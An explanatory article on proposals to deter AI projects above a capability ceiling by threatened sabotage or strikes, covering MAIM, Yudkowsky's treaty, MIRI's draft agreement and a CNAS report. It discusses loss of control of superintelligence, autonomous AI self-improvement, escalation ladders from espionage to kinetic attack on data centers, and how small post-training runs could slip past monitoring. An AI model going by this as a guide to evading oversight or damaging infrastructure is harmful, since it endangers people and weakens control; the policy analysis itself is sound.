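# Deterring AI projects that exceed a capability ceiling by threatening sabotage or military force

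## How deterrence works and what an AI project exposes to attack

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to make it fail or to inflict harm that outweighs the gain. Some strategists want governments to use it to keep artificial intelligence (AI) development below a ceiling (a limit on the capabilities of AI systems or on the computing power used to build them) by threatening to sabotage or bomb projects that cross it. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a standoff in which each power expects its rivals to disable any bid it makes for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. MAIM and similar proposals take most of their vocabulary from nuclear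 strategy, though data centers are very different targets from missile silos.

### Threats and red lines

Modern deterrence theory began with the atomic bomb. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946, in a passage that Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, quotes, that the chief purpose of military power must from then on be to avert wars. To avert a war by threat, a state has to get several things right at once. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists them, using Taiwan as its example. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted.)

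The United States wants to dissuade China from invading Taiwan. The red line, meaning the act that triggers a response, is the start of a large-scale attack. The threat is American military intervention and severe economic damage. It is credible if Beijing believes the United States has the capability to carry it out and the will to do so despite the losses. It must also be potent, meaning that the harm Beijing expects must outweigh what it hopes to gain. Two more of MIRI's conditions concern the red line. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to see the crossing. An invasion fleet easily meets both conditions, which is one reason territorial examples can make deterrence look simpler than it is.

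Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond failure, such as economic sanctions that would leave the aggressor worse off even if its troops won. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, a journal article on the theory of denial, notes that the two overlap. Destroying a data center used for a state's AI project, for example, would stop the work inside it and also cause billions of dollars in losses. Attacking an unrelated asset of the same state would only be punishment.

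A state may also use threats to stop something that has already begun. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, distinguishes deterring, which prevents an act, from compelling, which forces one. NATO kept forces in West Germany to deter a Soviet invasion. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States tried to compel Moscow to remove missiles already in Cuba. Complying is harder for a government that is being compelled, because stopping is a visible concession, whereas a government that never starts can claim it never meant to. A threat against AI projects serves to deter if the ceiling is well above what a rival has built, but amounts to a demand to shut down if the rival's project has already passed it.

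A preemptive attack forestalls an imminent attack, while a preventive attack forestalls a threat that may arise later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed in Sinai. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. An attack on a half-trained AI model would nearly always be preventive, since the model has harmed nobody yet and the attacker is acting on a forecast.

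*What Deters and Why* argues that a threat's value depends entirely on how the state considering aggression perceives it, and that such a state usually drifts toward war over months or years rather than deciding in a single calculation. The study finds that deterrence fails as often through an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism. Even a believable threat can fail if the target sees no tolerable alternative to the forbidden act, so strategists pair threats with assurance, a promise not to harm a target that complies. They also try to agree on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe. According to MIRI, a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the deterring state demonstrate its will in small steps.

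### Mutual Assured Destruction

The central case of deterrence in the Cold War was Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. This ability, which strategists call a secure second strike, depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find or hit in time, chiefly submarines hidden at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. If neither side can disarm the other, neither gains by shooting first, even in a crisis. Missile defenses become dangerous in this situation because a state with a working shield might believe it could strike first and survive the reply, and its rival, foreseeing this, might strike sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore deliberately kept themselves vulnerable by limiting anti-missile systems in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

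MAIM takes from nuclear deterrence the idea that shared vulnerability can keep the peace. But nuclear deterrence depends on weapons surviving an attack, while a threat to disable an AI project depends on the attack succeeding. How much of a project would survive depends on its parts.

### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is an effort to build a model at or near the current limit of capability. Engineers write code for a learning algorithm and run enormous amounts of data through it on specialized chips. This process, called training, adjusts billions of numerical settings called weights. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. The project needs hundreds of thousands of chips, buildings to house them, electricity, cooling, and researchers who know how to make it all work.

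The largest AI data centers have reached the scale of heavy industry. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch, a research institute, estimates the data centers' capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and says that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Ranking the sites by computing capacity gives a different order, because some have more efficient chips. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

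| Data center | Owner | Power for computing hardware (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

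The American rows come from Epoch AI's directory and the Chinese one from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is bigger than Horinger. It had about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but was still far behind the American leaders. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to the same data.

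Satellites can photograph much of this. The Federation of American Scientists studied commercial satellite images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee. According to its report, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify the main halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling towers, and can follow construction month by month. The blur of spinning cooling fans helped Epoch AI work out that a building at Horinger had started up. Satellite images don't show the chips or how they are used, and one facility can train a new model, serve customers, or do both at once. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they may occupy existing buildings in cities. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Intelligence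 agencies presumably see more than research institutes, but nobody outside government can say how much more.

The buildings and chips are also the parts that take longest to replace. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. At Horinger, a building has taken about two years from the start of its shell to full operation. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building, installing the racks and connecting the network takes about 150 days once the roof is on. Chips are hard to replace because few companies can produce the ones that frontier models need, and Taiwan is central to making them. China's difficulty in building a substitute industry shows how hard this supply chain is to replicate. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's AI chip production by 2027 would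 leave it below half of Nvidia's output. One constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The United States and China are exposed to attack in different ways. American companies own larger and more conspicuous sites, but they have many of them and closer access to the chip supply. The 96 data centers in Epoch's directory have 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, and losing the largest, New Carlisle, would remove about 7 percent of that total. Chinese developers have less computing power and would find any losses harder to replace.

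Code and weights can be backed up, so a developer whose data center burns down still has the model if a copy exists elsewhere, and needs only enough chips to resume. Backups also limit the damage from tampering, since developers save their progress during training and, as MIRI points out, can go back to the last version from before the damage. But an intruder who copies the weights gains the model too, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard weights from terrorists much as they guard the secrets of weapons of mass destruction. The staff's know-how is harder to copy than a file, but it also survives the loss of a building.

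### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Setting a ceiling in terms of computing power (compute) is attractive because chips are physical objects and compute tracks capability well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks. The relationship changes over time, however, because researchers keep finding better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this algorithmic progress as either a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or a rise in the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute. Effective compute, which accounts for both hardware and methods, is physical compute multiplied by how much more efficient current methods are than those of a reference year.

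*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a training run today would occupy all 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. After three years of 3-fold reductions, a run of the same length could reach the same capability with about 41,000, half of what Horinger has now. After three years of 60-fold reductions, it would need about five. A state enforcing a compute ceiling would have to lower it every year to keep the same limit on capability, and at some point the runs it wanted to prevent would fit in clusters too small to find.

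The high end of that range may be too high for a small hidden cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both give larger gains at larger scale. Much of the apparently steady yearly progress may therefore come from growing compute budgets, and a developer limited to a few thousand chips might progress more slowly. Algorithmic progress would then still erode a compute ceiling, but at a slower rate.

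### Why a state might fear a rival's project

Governments compete over many technologies without threatening to attack each other's laboratories. The case for treating AI differently starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever controlled it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop them from getting their way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a nuclear power could lose its ability to deter an attack, because an advanced AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers it needs to retaliate, or design an effective missile defense. These are conjectures about weapons nobody is known to possess, but a government that took them seriously would have to act before the weapons existed, while its own arsenal could still deter.

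The quickest route to such a lead would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do research and design their successors fully autonomously, rather than assisting human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would equal the labor of a million researchers. Their argument rests on a much smaller overall speedup of tenfold, which would be enough to compress a decade of progress into a year. A rival that started a few months behind could end up many years behind.

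The case for an attack depends largely on whether progress would really run away like this. If a recursion soon leveled off, or if its results spread quickly between countries, the leader would hold only the kind of advantage that states routinely tolerate, and an attack on its data centers would be hard to justify.

The other fear is that the builder loses control of what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outcome "highly likely and the default" if anyone launches a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. That is a judgment, but rivals need not fully share it to be alarmed, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them as much as its maker, and they would have had no say in how much risk to take. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues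 worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent if the alternative were to lose. Even a sincere promise not to use superintelligence against other countries would not reduce the danger of losing control of it.

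## Three proposals for using threats against AI projects

Strategists who share these fears disagree about who should make the threats and which limit to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to threaten each other's AI projects, and want them to do so in an orderly way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wants a treaty that caps AI development everywhere, with its members ready to bomb a data center that breaks the cap. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers, among other topics, how the United States might act alone to stop China.

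### Mutual threats between rivals

MAIM's proponents predict that a powerful state will sabotage a rival that comes close to superintelligence, whatever anyone advises. They recommend that states turn this tendency into a standoff with known limits and graduated responses. Someone could accept the prediction and still doubt that the standoff would be stable.

The prediction begins with the decisive strategic advantage that superintelligence might bring. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize speed more than any single superweapon. A state with superhuman scientists and engineers could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, so its rivals would never catch up. In the essay's example, an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A government in that position would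 see the project as a threat to its survival even if the builder meant well.

Two of the critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so a decisive lead is hard to imagine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if the leader fully automated its research first, and they point out that most frontier AI companies plan to do this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Statements like this are evidence of what companies intend, but much weaker evidence that the plan would work. However, the essay's argument depends only on governments taking the possibility seriously, and they can't safely assume that the leading companies are wrong.

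Governments would also have to notice in time. Wildeford and Delaney, with David Abecassis, doubt that states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against their technology, even when the stakes are low. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a skeptical think tank, partly agrees. Its *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes China as a competent actor with advanced espionage and a strong interest in tracking American AI. It also notes that a country with a large enough lead could use that lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI development. A rival that foresaw this would have a reason to act while it still could.

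The last step is that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer would rather spend on research. If each step holds, any state that bids for dominance must expect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, even without a treaty or announcement.

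Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs. The lowest is espionage, which a state uses to find out what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers damage the project, perhaps without anyone noticing the attack. The third is overt cyberattack, in which a state visibly disrupts data centers or their power supply. The fourth is a kinetic strike on the data centers. The fifth is broader hostilities, which extend the conflict beyond AI, for example through threats against unrelated assets. The middle three rungs work mainly by denial, and the top one by punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary because they expect the lower rungs to suffice.

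Game theory gives the prediction some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China, starting with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other, and 1 point if both do. A country that sabotages alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Sabotage then earns one point more than restraint whatever the other side does, so both countries sabotage and get 1 point each instead of 3. Root likewise finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

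The result depends on the assumption that sabotage benefits the side that carries it out, however the other side responds. That is a strong assumption for two nuclear powers, and a single-round game leaves out any fear of later revenge. The two sides in the game also attack each other's projects, whereas MAIM's proponents hope for a standoff in which each side holds back its own project because it expects an attack, and few attacks happen.

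Other evidence makes the claim that MAIM already exists look premature. In August 2026, almost a year and a half after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, CNAS was still urging American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene against a Chinese project. Secret plans may well exist, but a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and there is little sign that Washington has communicated one. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter on the post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the MAIM paper presented desired outcomes as inevitable, in a way that might make them come true. The commenter also praised the paper's candor, particularly in including missile strikes on data centers. The complaint has some force because deterrence depends on expectations. If enough officials read that their rivals will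 surely sabotage them, they may prepare to do the same.

#### Making the standoff stable

The recommendations aim to replace what Hendrycks and Khoja call "unstructured preemption". States would tell each other which AI activities they consider intolerable and how they would respond, starting with mild measures. They would keep discussing where the red lines should be as the technology changed. They would avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and would accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. The simplest version requires no treaty, although Hendrycks and Khoja think the more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

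MAIM is mainly meant to deter an intelligence recursion. Ordinary AI development could continue, including AI that assists human researchers. The ceiling is therefore a limit on how states advance AI, and a project could in principle grow very capable without crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a trigger because they consider the term too empty to shape a rival's expectations.

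Critics argue that a determined state might race anyway, since giving up its project voluntarily would be about as bad for it as losing the project to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that MAIM would be useful even then. Threats tied to a recursion would make that route riskier and so steer the rival toward other methods. Preparing for attacks would divert the rival's money and effort from research. And if the rival hardened its project while refusing inspections and negotiations, other states would have better evidence of hostile intent before they considered "sober next steps". They could misread that evidence, however, since a government might harden its data centers because it feared thieves or terrorists, a precaution that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend for model weights.

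MAIM also differs from MAD in what triggers an attack. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear strike and needs to know who launched it, whereas under MAIM, a state disrupts a project it regards as an imminent threat before the project has harmed anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this makes some common objections irrelevant. The prospect of sabotage can deter a developer even when nobody can trace it, because the developer would lose months of work whether or not it learned who was responsible.

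Proponents present these threats as a way to make attacks rarer, and deny that their proposal creates the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the premature attacks and faulty intelligence critics worry about are hazards of a race to superintelligence, and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But as well as predicting what governments will do, the essay calls sabotage of a bid for total power potentially "proportionate and justifiable", and says that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs were fully autonomously engineering its successors. These statements imply that some attacks would be right, even if the purpose of threatening them is to avoid carrying them out.

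#### Why not a moratorium or a monopoly?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with two alternatives. One is a voluntary moratorium, in which states agree to stop development when AI reaches certain dangerous capabilities. They object that militaries want many of those capabilities, such as skill at hacking. They also argue that without verification, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and so would continue itself. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect violations and prevent them from succeeding.

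The other alternative is a state monopoly, in which a government builds superintelligence before anyone else and uses it to secure lasting dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a project that large would be hard to conceal and would invite the Chinese sabotage that MAIM predicts, and that haste would raise the risk of losing control. But if China failed to notice the project or was afraid to attack it, an American monopoly would be more feasible than they suppose, though still dangerous.

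Hendrycks and Khoja, two proponents of MAIM, hope that the standoff would hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states could move to deterrence that relies more on verification. Location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers would gradually supplement spying and sabotage. They argue that governments will not rush to build verification systems without a strong motive, and that fear of sabotage could give them one.

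MIRI has studied a similar standoff from outside. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the institute's research agenda, describe a scenario called Threat of Sabotage, in which AI advances slowly because countries threaten to interfere with each other's progress. Actual sabotage may occur, but the threat alone could be enough. The agenda compares this with three other futures and rates the risks in each:

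| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are judgments by two researchers who favor a halt, not measurements. They reflect MIRI's view that a standoff, compared with light regulation, lowers the risk of losing control of AI but raises the risk of war.

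Barnett and Scher also point out that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and disrupt it. Foreign agencies can probably monitor today's huge training runs well and find plenty to attack, but this could change as methods change. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how states could move from the standoff to an agreement with verification.

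### Force behind a treaty

Under a treaty, members would accept the same ceiling they impose on others. Yudkowsky proposed such a treaty in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which TIME published in March 2023. A week earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was too little. He expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone on Earth, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

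Yudkowsky's article proposes a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, lowered over the years as algorithms improve. Governments would agree to shut down large computing clusters and track every advanced chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the ban, and should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

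Many readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks. In later posts, Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant conventional strikes, and he argued that a violator's nuclear arsenal should not deter members from stopping the project. He also rejected violence by individuals. He said only states should use force, and they should announce the rule in advance so that any country could avoid an attack by obeying it. He defended the article's bluntness by arguing that every law ultimately rests on force and that a writer who proposes a law should admit this.

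These clarifications narrow the proposal, but a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed state could still lead to nuclear war, and Yudkowsky openly accepts that possibility. He weighs it against the risk that a forbidden training run would kill everyone. If the run would probably do so, even a substantial risk of nuclear war might be the lesser evil, but a strike would be indefensible if the run would probably produce only a useful chatbot. People who disagree about the policy therefore mostly disagree about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone and how close any particular project is to building it.

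#### MIRI's draft agreement

The article was only a few pages long and left the details open. Two years later, MIRI's researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous AI development while leaving today's safe applications in use. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them. The draft also bans certain kinds of research, partly because better algorithms would let a violator do more with hidden hardware.

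The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. In training, one H100 typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility, with 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach the prohibited level. If all the chips at Colossus 2 could work on a single run at that rate, they would pass it in under 40 minutes.

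Frontier developers crossed this ceiling years ago. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times the computation limit to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Adopting the agreement would therefore require the leading companies to stop their main line of work, and a threat against a country that refused would be compulsion rather than deterrence. By contrast, no rival had yet crossed MAIM's red line when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it.

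The draft's enforcement provisions permit members to take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to, even if the state concerned has not signed the agreement. Except in an emergency, they should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips or use military force to destroy AI hardware. Their response must be necessary and proportionate, and they may not use it as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

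The members also agree not to treat a protective action that meets these conditions as aggression. This commitment is meant to settle in advance how the target will interpret an attack, which MAIM leaves to dialogue and signaling. It would help most if a company in a member state had broken the rules and the government was slow to stop it, and least against a nuclear-armed state that had refused to join and so had not made the commitment. Member governments might also disagree about whether the evidence was credible.

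MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers can show that progress can safely resume, which Barnett and Scher warn could take decades. They distinguish the halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let states stop AI development together if they chose to. States could build an Off Switch before agreeing that a halt was necessary, and Barnett and Scher argue that it would also help against terrorism and other dangers. They rate the risk of war as low for a halt coordinated worldwide, but that rating is little guide to the risk if a coalition imposed a halt on an unwilling great power.

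Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium without enforcement, so their criticism does not apply directly to MIRI's draft treaty. Both camps agree that restraint needs verification and a credible threat of force. They disagree more about the order. MAIM's proponents expect threats to come first and push governments toward inspections. MIRI wants the major powers to agree first and then use force against the few countries that hold out. The treaty would give an attacker wider support and clearer rules, but no government has the political will to adopt it now, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge. MAIM's standoff needs less cooperation at the start, so it protects its participants less against misunderstandings.

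### One-sided prevention

A state could also try to stop its rival while accepting no limit on itself. Barnett and Scher describe the most ambitious form of this, a US national project in which the government races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to take control of AI development worldwide. To succeed, the US would have to stay ahead, keep its models secure, avoid both war and loss of control, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage. They consider this plan unacceptably dangerous.

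The CNAS report considers something more limited. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program, published it on August 27, 2026. CNAS soon featured it in *Sharper* (2026), a collection on China and AI that appeared shortly before Xi Jinping was due in Washington. The report deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide range of tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence. It does not forecast whether or when AGI will arrive, but examines what would follow if AGI were imminent or already here.

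CNAS divides the competition into four successive phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to building it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. A country that has fallen behind might try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes suggests there that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last and most dangerous option is "kinetic attacks, meaning destroying things with missiles and bombs", according to a passage in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

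News coverage gave different impressions of what Stokes wanted the government to do with this list. Wilkins wrote that Stokes had called for readiness drills "up to and including military strikes", and joked that his idea was to bomb the competition. TechRadar wrote that he had suggested bombing Chinese data centers. An OECD incident database entry went further in its title, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although the database labels the entry's summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the OECD's official views.

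The report's recommendations are more cautious. CNAS advises the government to hold an exercise that explores "when and how" it might step in against a Chinese AGI project. Such an exercise could convince officials that a strike would be a disaster. At an online event on September 3, Stokes added that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The report therefore recommends studying strikes but not launching them. Still, asking "when and how" to intervene assumes that intervention may be acceptable, and a rival who hears about the exercise may reasonably treat it as preparation.

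The approach is one-sided. CNAS also recommends that the United States keep its technology from aiding Chinese AI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. It recommends discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels, but proposes no ceiling that would bind American developers. A Chinese government that stopped short of AGI would have to trust that the United States would stop too, or would not exploit its lead.

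Much of the report's analysis weakens the case for a strike. CNAS finds that Chinese AI researchers are less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and may remain so. It argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the first to build it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. If so, the second country would often have time to respond without a strike. The report also warns that AGI may arrive without a clear moment that outsiders could observe, which would make it hard to decide when to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja raise a similar objection to using AGI as a red line.

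Chinese reactions focused on the strikes. The headline of 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, called an American think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers "utterly reckless". The article objected that Stokes had used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an opinion piece in a Communist Party newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later served in the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas could become official policy in the same way. It also noted that Stokes had acknowledged the danger of military escalation.

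Global Times misread one of Stokes's remarks. He had said at the event that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and the newspaper took this as an admission that policy impact was his goal from the start. In context, he was describing how an earlier generation of officials had learned about nuclear weapons. The article's more serious worry is that if governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, none of them will be safe. TechRadar similarly asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself. Advocates of one-sided prevention have no good answer, since each country can describe its own AI as defensive and the other's as a threat. MAIM at least accepts that each country can threaten the other's projects.

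These reactions show that the other side can interpret a recommendation to study intervention as a proposal to attack, though they cannot show how the Chinese government would respond to an actual ultimatum.

| Proposal | Who threatens whom | Ceiling | Means | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Rival powers threaten each other | No bid for dominance, especially through an intelligence recursion | Five rungs, from espionage to broader hostilities | Some years of delay, then deterrence based on verification |
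| Yudkowsky's TIME article | Treaty members threaten any country that builds a forbidden cluster | A worldwide compute limit that falls over time | Conventional airstrikes as a last resort | An indefinite halt |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Members threaten violators and non-members | 10²⁴ operations per training run, plus limits on research | Sanctions first, then cyber operations, seizure of chips or military force | A halt until development can safely resume |
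| CNAS report | The United States studies intervention against China | AGI in China, with no limit on American developers | Sabotage, cyberattack and kinetic strikes as options to study | Continued competition, with some diplomacy |

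## The red line and how a breach would be detected

These proposals draw the red line in different places. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act against an intelligence recursion, while MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above a fixed amount of compute. States could also forbid AI systems with certain dangerous capabilities, or limit the advanced chips and chip factories a country may have. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for MIRI, judges a red line by whether it covers every route to the unwanted act, and whether other states can monitor it and communicate it clearly.

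The red line is meant to stop rivals from building a superintelligence that could dominate other states or escape control. If a rival can build one without crossing the line, the threat protects nobody. If outsiders can't tell whether a rival has crossed it, they may act too late or attack a project that hasn't. Rivals also need to know where the line is so they can choose to stay behind it.

### Four candidate lines

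| Red line | Does building superintelligence require crossing it? | Can other states monitor it? | Can states communicate it clearly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research | Probably, if human-led research is too slow | Poorly, without access to the developer | Easy to name, hard to measure |
| Named dangerous capabilities | Probably, since general AI would have most of them | Only by testing the model | Yes, if states agree on the tests |
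| Training compute | Yes at first, less so as algorithms improve | Well for huge runs, badly for small ones | Yes, as a number |
| Concentration of chips or chip factories | Yes, while frontier AI needs huge clusters | Better than the others | Yes, as a count |

Two governments could state a ban on recursion in one sentence, and it would target the activity that MAIM's proponents fear most. But a developer might reach superintelligence without breaching the ban if people still directed the research while AI systems did most of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja would count this as a partial success, because they want threats to steer developers toward less risky methods. This outcome would do little to reassure a rival whose main fear was falling permanently behind.

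*Superintelligence Strategy* also names some critical capabilities in an appendix, including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. A test of such skills could be more exact than a definition of autonomy. However, MIRI points out that frontier AI improves broadly. A company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, so a ban on one skill may in practice forbid most progress. Developers also can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, so they might cross the line by accident. Models keep improving after their main training, as developers refine them or connect them to software that lets them act on their own. A model that was below the line when inspectors tested it could be above it a few months later.

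A limit on training compute can be stated as a single number, but states would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. Barnett and Scher add that how easily other states could detect and disrupt a breach depends on which stage of training produces the dangerous capability. Pre-training, the long initial run through an enormous amount of data, uses thousands of chips, so other states could probably find and disrupt it. Post-training, which refines an existing model, can take much less computing power. If a small amount of it were enough to make a model dangerous, other states might have no warning.

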